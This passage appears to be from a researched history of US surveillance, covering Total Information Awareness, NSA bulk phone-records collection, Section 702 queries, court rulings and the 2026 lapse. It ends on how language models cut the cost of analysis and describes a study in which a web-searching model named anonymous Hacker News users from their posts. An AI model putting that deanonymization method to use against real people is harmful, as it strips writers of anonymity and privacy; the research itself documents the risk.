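The announced program, Total Information Awareness, belonged to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA wanted software that could search credit card, medical, travel and police records together for patterns that might precede an attack. Its head was John Poindexter, a retired admiral best known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts the 2003 budget at $137.5 million for research on the components and $10 million for combining them into a prototype.

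Early in 2003 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Wyden that would stop funding unless the government explained the program in detail by 20 May. DARPA sent its report and changed the program's name from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness. That summer it emerged that Poindexter's office was also paying for a website where people could bet on future terrorist attacks. Wyden said this gave him one more reason to keep pressing, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). In September Congress ended the program's funding and closed the office.

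The same law let some of the work continue by allowing agencies to use certain analysis tools in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens (Congressional Record, 2003). *TIA Lives On*, a magazine article from 2006, traced two of the projects to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office that did research for the intelligence agencies. The prototype continued there under the name Basketball, and a set of tools for anticipating attacks became Topsail. Sniffen (2004) reported for the Associated Press that Congress had also left alone a similar $64 million program that ARDA was already running.

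Congress therefore stopped one office from assembling Americans' records, but research on how to analyse such records moved out of public view. As with the national data center in the 1960s, Congress could act early because the plan was public.

### The President's program

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept, without a court order, calls and emails entering or leaving the United States if one party appeared to belong to al-Qaeda or an allied group. He also let the agency begin *bulk collection* of telephone and internet metadata, again without a court order. Bulk collection means gathering data on many people without first choosing each of them as a target.

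Very few people reviewed the program's legality. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community, says that one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote all the early opinions supporting the program, and that his immediate superior did not know about the program. Yoo argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 could not restrict the President's power to conduct national security searches. He did not mention that the Act allows warrantless wiretaps for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the Act to apply in wartime. Bush renewed his authorization about every 45 days, each time with a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Officials who worked on these assessments called them the "scary memos".

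The lawyers who took over from Yoo in 2003 concluded that his opinions did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for Attorney General John Ashcroft, refused to approve the program's next renewal. Two senior White House officials took the papers to Ashcroft in intensive care, but he told them that Comey was in charge. The next day, Bush renewed the program without the Justice Department's approval. Comey and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and within a week Bush agreed to changes.

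The main result of the threatened mass resignations was that the NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk. Four months later, a judge of the secret foreign intelligence court allowed the agency to resume under new restrictions and the court's supervision. The NSA kept collecting telephone records throughout.

The *New York Times* revealed the wiretaps in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. It did not mention the telephone records. The administration put the wiretaps under court orders in 2007. In 2008 Congress gave the agencies broader power over international communications than Bush had claimed for the wiretaps, in a law that includes Section 702.

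### A secret reading of "relevant"

The article still worried the telephone companies that were supplying records. (One large company, Qwest, had refused to take part.) Reporters at *USA Today* were also investigating the records in early 2006, so the government looked for a way to have a court order the companies to help. It chose Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the October 2001 counterterrorism law. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records for an investigation.

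Congress was debating the renewal of Section 215 at the time, and in March 2006 it added a requirement that the records be "relevant" to an authorized investigation. Nobody mentioned in the public debate that government lawyers planned to use the section to collect the whole country's calling records. Two months later, the lawyers asked the secret court to approve that collection. They conceded that most of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because the NSA's method of analysis worked only on a complete collection. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request in a ten-page order on 24 May 2006, without an opinion explaining why. The court did not write an opinion on the program until August 2013, after the leak.

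The fullest public account of the program is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures, called the government's reading of "relevant" circular and unlimited. If a collection counts as relevant because it is large enough to contain something useful, the government could demand any records by asking for all of them. The board also noted that the statute lets the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records, and contains no provision for handing over new ones every day.

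The government was right that investigators can trace a new suspect's past calls only if someone has kept records of them. But federal rules already required telephone companies to keep billing records for 18 months, so the NSA's own copy mainly added speed, a longer history and the ability to follow a chain of calls from one company's customers to another's.

### Three hops from a suspect

The court renewed its order about every 90 days. Each company under the order had to send the NSA its new call records daily. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not names, the content of calls or the location of mobile phones. The NSA deleted them after five years unless they had turned up in a search.

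An analyst who wanted to search the records needed a starting number, called a *seed*. One of 22 officials had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization. This standard is lower than probable cause, and no judge reviewed the individual decisions. The first *hop* returned every number that had been in contact with the seed. The second hop added every number in contact with those, and the third added the contacts of the numbers added in the second.

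The board worked out how quickly this grows. Suppose each number has 75 contacts who are not already in the chain.

| Hop | Calculation | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

Assuming that every contact is new makes the total too high, because friends and colleagues tend to call the same people. If half of the contacts at the second and third hops were already in the chain, the third hop would add about 105,000 numbers. The NSA also removed some numbers with very many callers, which might otherwise have connected thousands of strangers. Even so, an official who approved one suspicious number gave an analyst access to the call records of about as many people as live in a small city.

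The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012. On the board's assumptions, their chains would cover more than 120 million numbers if none overlapped. That year the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and copy the results into a separate database called the *corporate store*. Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they did not suspect the number they were searching for, and the court's orders did not require a record of those searches. The strictest rule therefore applied to taking records out of the main database, and the protections after that were much weaker.

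Very little of this information reached investigators. From May 2006 to May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers. Computers could follow the chains with almost no human effort, but someone still had to decide which numbers were worth an FBI agent's time.

### Violations and doubts inside the NSA

In January 2009 the Justice Department discovered that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules every day since the first order. An automated system compared incoming records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000. The NSA said it had thought the rules covered only archived records. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told the court that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. In a separate lapse, 31 analysts had searched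 the database without realizing it.

Walton no longer trusted the government to follow the orders, and in March 2009 he began requiring the court's approval for each seed, a rule that lasted about six months. He let the collection continue because officials had sworn that it was vital to national security and he had no other source of information. The board later found no significant intentional misuse and attributed the violations to the program's size and complexity.

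Some NSA officials doubted that the program was worth having. *Pre-Snowden Debate About NSA Call-Records Collection Program* (Schneier, 2014) quotes an Associated Press report that a senior codebreaker raised an objection with Alexander in 2009. He said that storing nearly every American's calling records changed the character of an agency meant to spy on foreigners. The objection led the Obama administration to consider ending the collection, but it decided not to. Dilanian (2015) reported for the Associated Press that officials again discussed giving up the program in the months before the leak, because its costs seemed to outweigh its meagre benefits. After the leak, the NSA's leaders strongly defended the program. Both accounts come from officials who spoke afterwards, when they had reason to distance themselves from it, but in both, internal critics got no further than discussion.

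Members of Congress who knew about the program could not describe it either. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from saying what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked Director of National Intelligence James Clapper whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly".

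### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old NSA contractor working in Hawaii, copied many secret documents and gave them to journalists in Hong Kong. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first of them, a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records daily. Articles the next day described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Later articles covered British taps on undersea cables, NSA efforts to weaken encryption and the interception of traffic between Google's data centers. The United States charged Snowden with espionage, and he has lived in Russia since.

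In February 2013, before the leak, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another NSA program because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications. The leaked order allowed customers of the Verizon subsidiary it named to show that their phone records were being collected. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was one of those customers, and it sued within a week of the leak. In December 2013 one federal judge found the phone program probably unconstitutional, while another dismissed the ACLU's case. The judges disagreed largely over whether *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 decision about a single suspect's dialled numbers, could justify collecting everyone's for years.

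The leak also led to the oversight board's first major investigation. The board had no members from 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the *Guardian*'s article. In January 2014 it reported that it had not found "a single instance" in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Three of the board's five members concluded that the program was illegal and should end, while two disagreed.

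That month President Obama limited searches to two hops and required the court's approval for each seed. By the board's figures, dropping the third hop cut the reach of a search by a factor of about 75.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The court objected to calling records relevant because they might become useful "at some unknown time in the future" (Steptoe, *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*). It left the constitutional question open and did not order the collection to stop (Justia, *ACLU v. Clapper*, 2015). Section 215 was about to expire, and the judges preferred to let Congress decide.

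Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015. The Act left the records with the telephone companies and required the government to get a court order for each search term, which could be used to obtain records up to two hops away. It also let the secret court hear from outside lawyers in important cases and required the government to publish redacted versions or summaries of the court's significant opinions. The NSA's bulk collection ended that November, fourteen years after it began and two and a half years after the leak.

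### The case for secrecy

Officials argue that people under surveillance change their habits once they know what an agency can see. In late 2001 they expected further attacks and thought applications to the secret court took too long. Michael Hayden, who then ran the NSA, later said that the President's program would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier.

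Clapper told the Senate that Snowden's leak was the most damaging theft of intelligence in the country's history and that terrorists were changing how they communicated. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden and some journalists who worked with him dispute the committee's account. Most of the evidence of harm is classified, so outsiders can confirm that officials believed the damage was serious but cannot measure it.

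The argument is strongest for operations against foreign targets, where a leak can reveal which system or person an agency is watching, and much weaker for the telephone program. The board thought the government should have said publicly, when Congress was renewing Section 215, that it meant to use the law for bulk collection. Officials could have done that without naming a company or a suspect.

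Secrecy also made the President's program less useful. The inspectors general found that too few of the CIA's working analysts knew about it to make full use of its reports, while FBI agents complained that its leads lacked detail. The inspectors general concluded that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Mueller defended it, arguing that a low "percentage of hits" did not make a program worthless. A single hit could justify the expense if it prevented a large attack, but that argument would support continuing the program no matter how often it failed.

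### Wikipedia after June 2013

Surveillance may also affect people whom no analyst ever looks at, if they avoid lawful activities that might seem suspicious. Jonathon Penney tested this in *Chilling Effects* by examining how often people viewed Wikipedia articles on 48 topics, such as "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the topics from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

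Penney fitted one trend line to views in the months before June 2013 and another to views in the months after. The two lines should roughly meet if the revelations had no effect, but views dropped immediately by more than 30 percent, according to *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. Views had been rising before June 2013 and declined afterwards. Traffic to a comparison group of articles about American security agencies fell much less, according to AzVision's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*.

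The comparison makes a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely explanation, but other causes remain possible. The page counts left out mobile phones, so readers who switched from computers to phones would have dropped out of the data. That could explain part of the gradual decline, but it is a weaker explanation for a sudden drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 also probably sent many people to articles about terrorism just before the point where Penney split the data, which would exaggerate the fall. With only 32 monthly totals, a few unusual months can shift both trend lines.

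Earlier research found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after June 2013. The two studies measured different behaviour. Together they make some effect likely, but its size is uncertain. The readers were responding to news of surveillance that had gone on for years, and while it was secret they could neither worry about it nor object to it.

### The replacement and its end

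The USA FREEDOM Act's narrower program still collected hundreds of millions of records. According to the government's annual reports, the NSA received 151 million call records from 42 targets in 2016 and 534 million from 40 targets in 2017. The trade publication FCW reported that the NSA received more than 434 million from 11 targets in 2018, or about 39 million per target. These totals count calls and texts, not people, and include duplicates, so two people who texted each other all day could account for thousands of records.

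In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had received under the program since 2015, because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to have. It tried to fix the problem, but the errors recurred, and it suspended the program early in 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program had cost more than $100 million in three years of operation. The *New York Times* reported that it had only twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have. Alexander, who had defended the original version, said the new one was "perhaps not useful", according to CBS News' *Former NSA director would support ending phone data collection program*.

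The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the authority permanent, but Congress extended it only to 15 March 2020. The House and Senate then passed different renewal bills, and President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, threatened a veto. Section 215 lapsed, except for investigations already under way. That left the 1998 law, which covers only transport and communications carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. It also requires specific facts suggesting that the person in the records is a foreign power or its agent.

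The lapse may not bind a president who claims another source of authority. Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that month that the President could conduct such surveillance under Executive Order 12333 without Congress's approval (Herchenroeder, 2020, *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*). That order governs intelligence work that the 1978 Act does not cover, and presidents can amend it without a vote in Congress. The oversight board had written a detailed report on activities under the order, but intelligence officials directed the board not to release it.

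## Searching communications already collected, 2008 to 2026

The NSA's telephone program showed analysts who had called whom, and it produced little. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages themselves, and they value it far more. They may target only foreigners abroad, but they also receive whatever Americans write to those foreigners and can later search it for an American by name without a warrant. Most of the argument over Section 702 is about these searches rather than the collection.

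### From certification to query

For surveillance under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the secret foreign intelligence court *certifications* once a year. These describe the kinds of information they want, without naming any individual. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the international drug trade. The agencies also submit their rules for choosing targets, handling what they collect and searching it, and the court decides whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025, the court refused to approve the drug certification because the rules did not explicitly set the higher standard that the law requires for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version seven weeks later.

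The agencies then choose their targets without going back to the court. Suppose an NSA analyst wants to target a chemicals dealer in Istanbul. The analyst must explain in writing why the dealer appears to be a foreigner outside the United States, and why the dealer's email address is likely to yield information on one of the approved subjects. The government orders the American company that runs the dealer's email account to hand over the messages. Justice Department lawyers review the targeting decision afterwards. In 2025 the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets, 30 percent more than two years earlier.

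If a pharmacist in Ohio writes to the dealer, the company hands over that message too. The law forbids the agencies from targeting the dealer to reach the pharmacist, but it lets them store the message, generally for up to five years. ODNI reports the number of foreign targets but not the number of Americans who corresponded with them.

The NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center each keep their own store of collected communications. The FBI's is by far the smallest, because it receives messages only from targets relevant to a full FBI national security investigation. Such targets made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, or about 10,600.

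In the last step, the query, an FBI agent enters the pharmacist's name, telephone number or email address, and the system returns any matching messages. The agent needs a specific factual reason to expect the search to return foreign intelligence, but not probable cause or a judge's approval. To intercept the pharmacist's messages directly, the FBI would need an order from the court and probable cause to believe that the pharmacist was a foreign agent. The agencies had such orders against an estimated 49 Americans in 2025, while the FBI alone searched its Section 702 data for 7,413 terms linked to Americans. Both figures include permanent residents and some organizations. One person can account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses, but that can explain only a small part of the difference.

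### What the counts include

FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which cites the bureau's own statistics. ODNI's figures for the last three years also include the other agencies' searches.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
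| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and counterterrorism center search terms for Americans | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |

The FBI's yearly figures run from December to November and count distinct terms, so an agent who searches for the same address every day for a year adds one to the total. But batch searches can inflate the total. If an agent runs 50 terms together and one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

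Part of the long decline probably came from eliminating searches that nobody needed. The FBI's system used to include Section 702 data automatically, so an agent looking up a name in the bureau's files could search intercepted messages without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI changed the default, and agents must now choose to include the data. The bureau counted nearly 3 million search terms that year, many of them from a single investigation into foreign hackers.

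The lowest figure, for 2024, is the least reliable. The Brennan Center describes a March 2025 court opinion about a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search Section 702 data for information about Americans without anyone counting or tracking the searches. Justice Department officials discovered it in August 2024. The reported figure rose 34 percent the next year, to 7,413, an increase ODNI calls slight. Some of that increase may reflect better counting.

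Americans' details also circulate in intelligence reports, and the query counts don't include these. The NSA usually replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", and officials who need the name can ask for it. But the number of reports that named an American person or company outright rose from 1,243 in 2023 to 2,000 in 2025. The NSA does not record which source supplied each name, so some may have come from other kinds of surveillance.

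### Improper searches and new rules

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standard, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. One analyst ran a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and Justice Department reviewers found adequate grounds for only eight of the search terms. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread". The public learned of them in 2023, when the government declassified the court's opinions.

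Congress responded in April 2024 with a law that renewed Section 702 for two years and made many of the FBI's internal reforms compulsory. Agents must take training every year, write down a reason before each search for an American, and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent serious harm or to meet legal duties such as giving defendants material that may help them. Searches under the legal-duties exception rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025.

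The same law widened the collection by adding the drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence. It also let the government send orders to many more companies, including any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Hotels, restaurants and a few others are exempt. An amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' communications failed in the House in a 212-212 tie.

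The new approval rules seem to have helped. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had adopted all the required query reforms and that improper searches had fallen substantially, as quoted by Klein (2026) in Senate Judiciary Committee testimony supporting renewal. But the people who approve the searches work for the FBI, and the audits cover only searches that the system records. For a time, neither check covered the filtering tool.

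A more recent court opinion might show how well the reforms work, but the government has kept it secret. Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that the opinion, dated 17 March 2026, describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans. The Senate intelligence committee's leaders from both parties had asked the administration to release it by 15 May, but it did not. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argued in late October that the continued secrecy broke the law. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to review significant opinions for release, a period that would have ended in mid-September. Until the opinion is released, outsiders can't judge whether it concerns a few serious cases or a general failure of the rules.

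### The Hasbajrami case

In September 2011, the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, as he was about to fly from New York to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. While he was serving his sentence, the government revealed that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. The trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping the right to appeal.

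The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that the federal appeals court in New York approved the collection in December 2019, because agencies that lawfully intercept a foreigner's email do not need a warrant for an American's replies. The judges treated searching the collected messages as a separate event that must itself be reasonable. Police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it, and the judges drew a similar distinction between holding a message and searching for it. They thought searching a huge store of messages for one American, without any reason to suspect that person, began to resemble a general warrant search. But they did not know what searches the FBI had run on Hasbajrami, so they sent the case back.

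Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall answered their question in a decision that became public in January 2025, holding that the FBI had needed a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies if the purpose goes beyond ordinary law enforcement and if getting a warrant would hinder the work. Hall accepted the first point but not the second, because agents had run the searches over many months and the government had not explained what a warrant would have delayed. She still let prosecutors keep the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

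The surveillance court disagrees with Hall. In 2024 it held that the Fourth Amendment does not require a warrant for these queries, because the rules for targeting, handling and searching are reasonable taken together. This reasoning lets strict rules at one step make up for loose ones at another. It works reasonably well for the foreign target, since an analyst must justify that choice in writing, but less well for the pharmacist in Ohio, because the rules for choosing targets assess only the dealer. Hall's approach is close to that of Germany's constitutional court in the Palantir case.

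The appeals court heard the case again on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), and does not appear to have ruled since. If it upholds Hall's decision, the two courts' rules will conflict. The surveillance court would still allow the FBI to search without a warrant, but trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude what the FBI found. Few defendants will be able to raise the issue. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain foreign intelligence surveillance.

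### European rules for each stage

The European Court of Human Rights also divides surveillance into stages. After the Snowden leak, civil-liberties groups and journalists challenged Britain's tapping of undersea cables. The court's Grand Chamber decided the case, *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, in May 2021 and distinguished four stages: an agency intercepts and briefly stores communications, applies search terms to them, has analysts examine the results, and then keeps, uses or shares what they find. The court held that each stage intrudes on privacy more than the one before, so the law must provide safeguards at every stage.

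The court accepted bulk interception in principle but found three faults in the British system. A minister had authorized the interception without approval from anyone independent of the government. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms. And analysts could use terms linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without prior approval inside the agency. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought the ruling far too permissive and wrote that it had opened the gates to "an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe".

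Britain had already replaced the law at issue. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers still issue interception warrants, but a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve each one before it takes effect. The commissioner reviews whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. In some urgent cases, approval can come up to three working days after the warrant is issued.

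The Act also requires British analysts to get a further warrant, again from a minister and a judge, before they search collected communications for the content of messages to or from someone they know to be in Britain. The standard is necessity and proportionality rather than probable cause, and the rule does not cover metadata. Still, a major intelligence service works under a rule much like the one American agencies call unworkable.

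European law also protects more people. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain must respect the privacy of people abroad if it intercepts their messages on British territory. The American warrant proposals cover only searches for Americans, so they would not protect the dealer in Istanbul.

### Whether a warrant would be workable

American officials say that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a good reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but it does not measure how much the searches for Americans contribute. The agencies say they often need these searches at the start of an inquiry, before they could have probable cause. A victim of foreign hackers, for instance, may not be suspected of anything. The FBI estimated that 786 of its search terms in 2025 were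 mainly meant to protect the American concerned. A search can also clear someone, for example by showing that a traveller merely shares a terrorist's name.

Critics of a warrant rule also doubt that the court could handle the work. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that the court's judges serve part-time and issued 352 orders requiring probable cause in 2023. One application for each of the FBI's 7,413 search terms would multiply that workload by about 21, before counting the other agencies. But a single application could cover all of one person's terms, and Congress could require a warrant for reading the results rather than for running the search. When FBI staff searched for material in connection with court cases in 2025, they opened results from only 245 of 1,081 queries. A warrant rule would also be much easier to carry out now than in 2022, when the FBI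 used 119,383 terms.

The bill that Wyden and others introduced in March 2026 makes exceptions for emergencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that when an American is really involved in a threat, the agencies will usually have enough evidence for a warrant. This argument answers the concern about suspects better than the concern about victims. For victims, a search with their consent might be more suitable.

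In September 2023, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed a compromise in which a judge would approve searches for Americans, but the government would have to show only that a search was reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. Agents already apply this standard themselves, so the proposal would change who decides. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replied that requiring a court order under any standard would cripple the searches. If so, the main obstacle is delay rather than lack of evidence, and more judges or a faster procedure could reduce the delay.

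### An oversight board without members

The board approved that proposal by three votes to two, although all five members considered Section 702 valuable. The majority found that the agencies had not shown that searches for Americans had "nearly as significant value" as the program overall. Few outsiders could have tested the agencies' claims as the board did, because its members can read classified files and question officials. They can publish what they find if the government declassifies it, but they cannot stop a program or order an agency to change it. The board's 2014 report helped end the bulk collection of telephone records because the President and Congress acted on it, but Congress did not adopt the 2023 proposal.

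The president appoints the board's members with the Senate's consent, and by law no more than three may belong to the same party. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving one member and no quorum. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May Judge Reggie Walton, who had supervised the telephone program as a surveillance court judge in 2009, ruled that the removals were unlawful. He reasoned that the board could not oversee the president's agencies independently if the president could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended the ruling in July while it considered the government's appeal.

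The board still published a review in September 2025, which found that the agencies had successfully updated their privacy policies under a 2022 executive order. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the board can no longer issue critical reports. So when Congress debated Section 702 in 2026, it had the inspector general's findings on the FBI's searches but no new study by the board.

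### The lapse of 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date to force itself to reconsider the law regularly. The 2024 renewal was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress extended it to 12 June. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and political ally, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The House rejected another extension on 11 June, and the next day the law expired for the first time since 2008.

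Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing certifications and orders to companies remain in force until their own expiry dates. Until then, companies must comply, the court can compel them, and the law protects them from lawsuits for helping. The law's expiry date is a weaker check than it seems, because the government could extend collection to 17 March 2027 by renewing the certification shortly before the law was due to end.

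Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. The new Congress is more likely to demand a warrant rule, so supporters of the existing law wanted to renew it before the new members arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before January, warning that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702". The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote that delay would endanger American lives.

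Opponents of Section 702 also object to renewing it through the defense bill, because members of Congress who want a warrant rule would have to vote against the whole defense budget to resist the renewal. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups asking congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the bill. As of early December, Congress had not restored the law or decided whether to include it in the defense bill.

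If Congress does nothing by 17 March, the agencies will generally need a separate court order, based on probable cause, for each foreigner whose messages they want from an American company. In 2025 they had 606 targets under orders of that kind, compared with 349,823 under Section 702, so they would have to give up most of this collection or find another legal basis for it. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap without a vote in Congress.

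## What AI does to the cost of inference, 2023 to 2026

When an FBI agent searches the Section 702 data, a computer finds the matching messages and a person reads them. Intelligence agencies have divided the work this way since the 1960s, when an NSA computer began picking names out of telegrams. Computers could match a name or a number, but only a person could work out what a message meant. Since about 2023, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have been able to do much of that reading cheaply. Related models do the same for photographs and video.

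### The analyst's work, task by task

A lot of intercepted speech used to wait for a translator, so the FBI accumulated 1.2 million hours of unheard audio. The bureau now has software for this work. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* lists transcription and summarization among the FBI's uses of AI in 2025, and MeriTalk adds translation. Biometric Update notes that the bureau's uses of AI are heavily concentrated in tasks like these, where it saves time and labour.

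Language models can also help analysts choose what to read first. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of its AI systems, describes a model that has processed tips to ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, since May 2025. For each tip submitted online, the model writes a short summary in English, whatever the original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts can then start with the cases that look urgent, whereas the CIA's Operation CHAOS had no such tool to help with its backlog.

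Linking records used to require someone to notice that two files concerned the same person. According to FedScoop, the Justice Department has used generative AI from Palantir since June 2025 for the "integration and analysis of case information". MeriTalk reports that FBI systems also track vehicles across places and times and link them to people.

Most older surveillance systems needed a name or number to start from. A Stasi clerk looked up a surname, and an NSA analyst entered a suspicious telephone number. Software that looks for unusual patterns can start with everyone's data and produce the names itself, so an agency no longer needs a suspect first.

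### Naming anonymous writers

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2023 that language models could infer Reddit users' locations, incomes and occupations from their comments, at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do it. The models described the writers but did not name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to identify people.

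To check the results, the researchers needed users whose names they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts. Then they gave the summary to a model that could search the web and asked it who the person was.

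The model correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the other 86, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues say a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues but could need hours to follow them up.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, because people who link to a LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the model found between 25 and 52 percent. A more realistic test used partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with scientists. The model apparently identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves because they had no list of correct answers.

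People who write little online are still harder to identify. In another experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user's comments across them. When tuned so that 90 percent of its matches were right, the model matched 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned at least ten.

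Having more accounts to search protects people only modestly. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, they increased the number of candidate accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, which would have given an investigator reading every account 89 times as much work. At the same level of accuracy, the share of matches they found fell only from 68 to 55 percent.

The study's least certain estimate is that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, the method could find about 9 percent of those matches, with nine out of ten of its answers correct. The researchers tested it on only about 5,000 profiles that had no match. Even if it made no mistakes on them, its true error rate on such profiles could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, it would produce more than 60 wrong names for every right one.

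### The price of a million profiles

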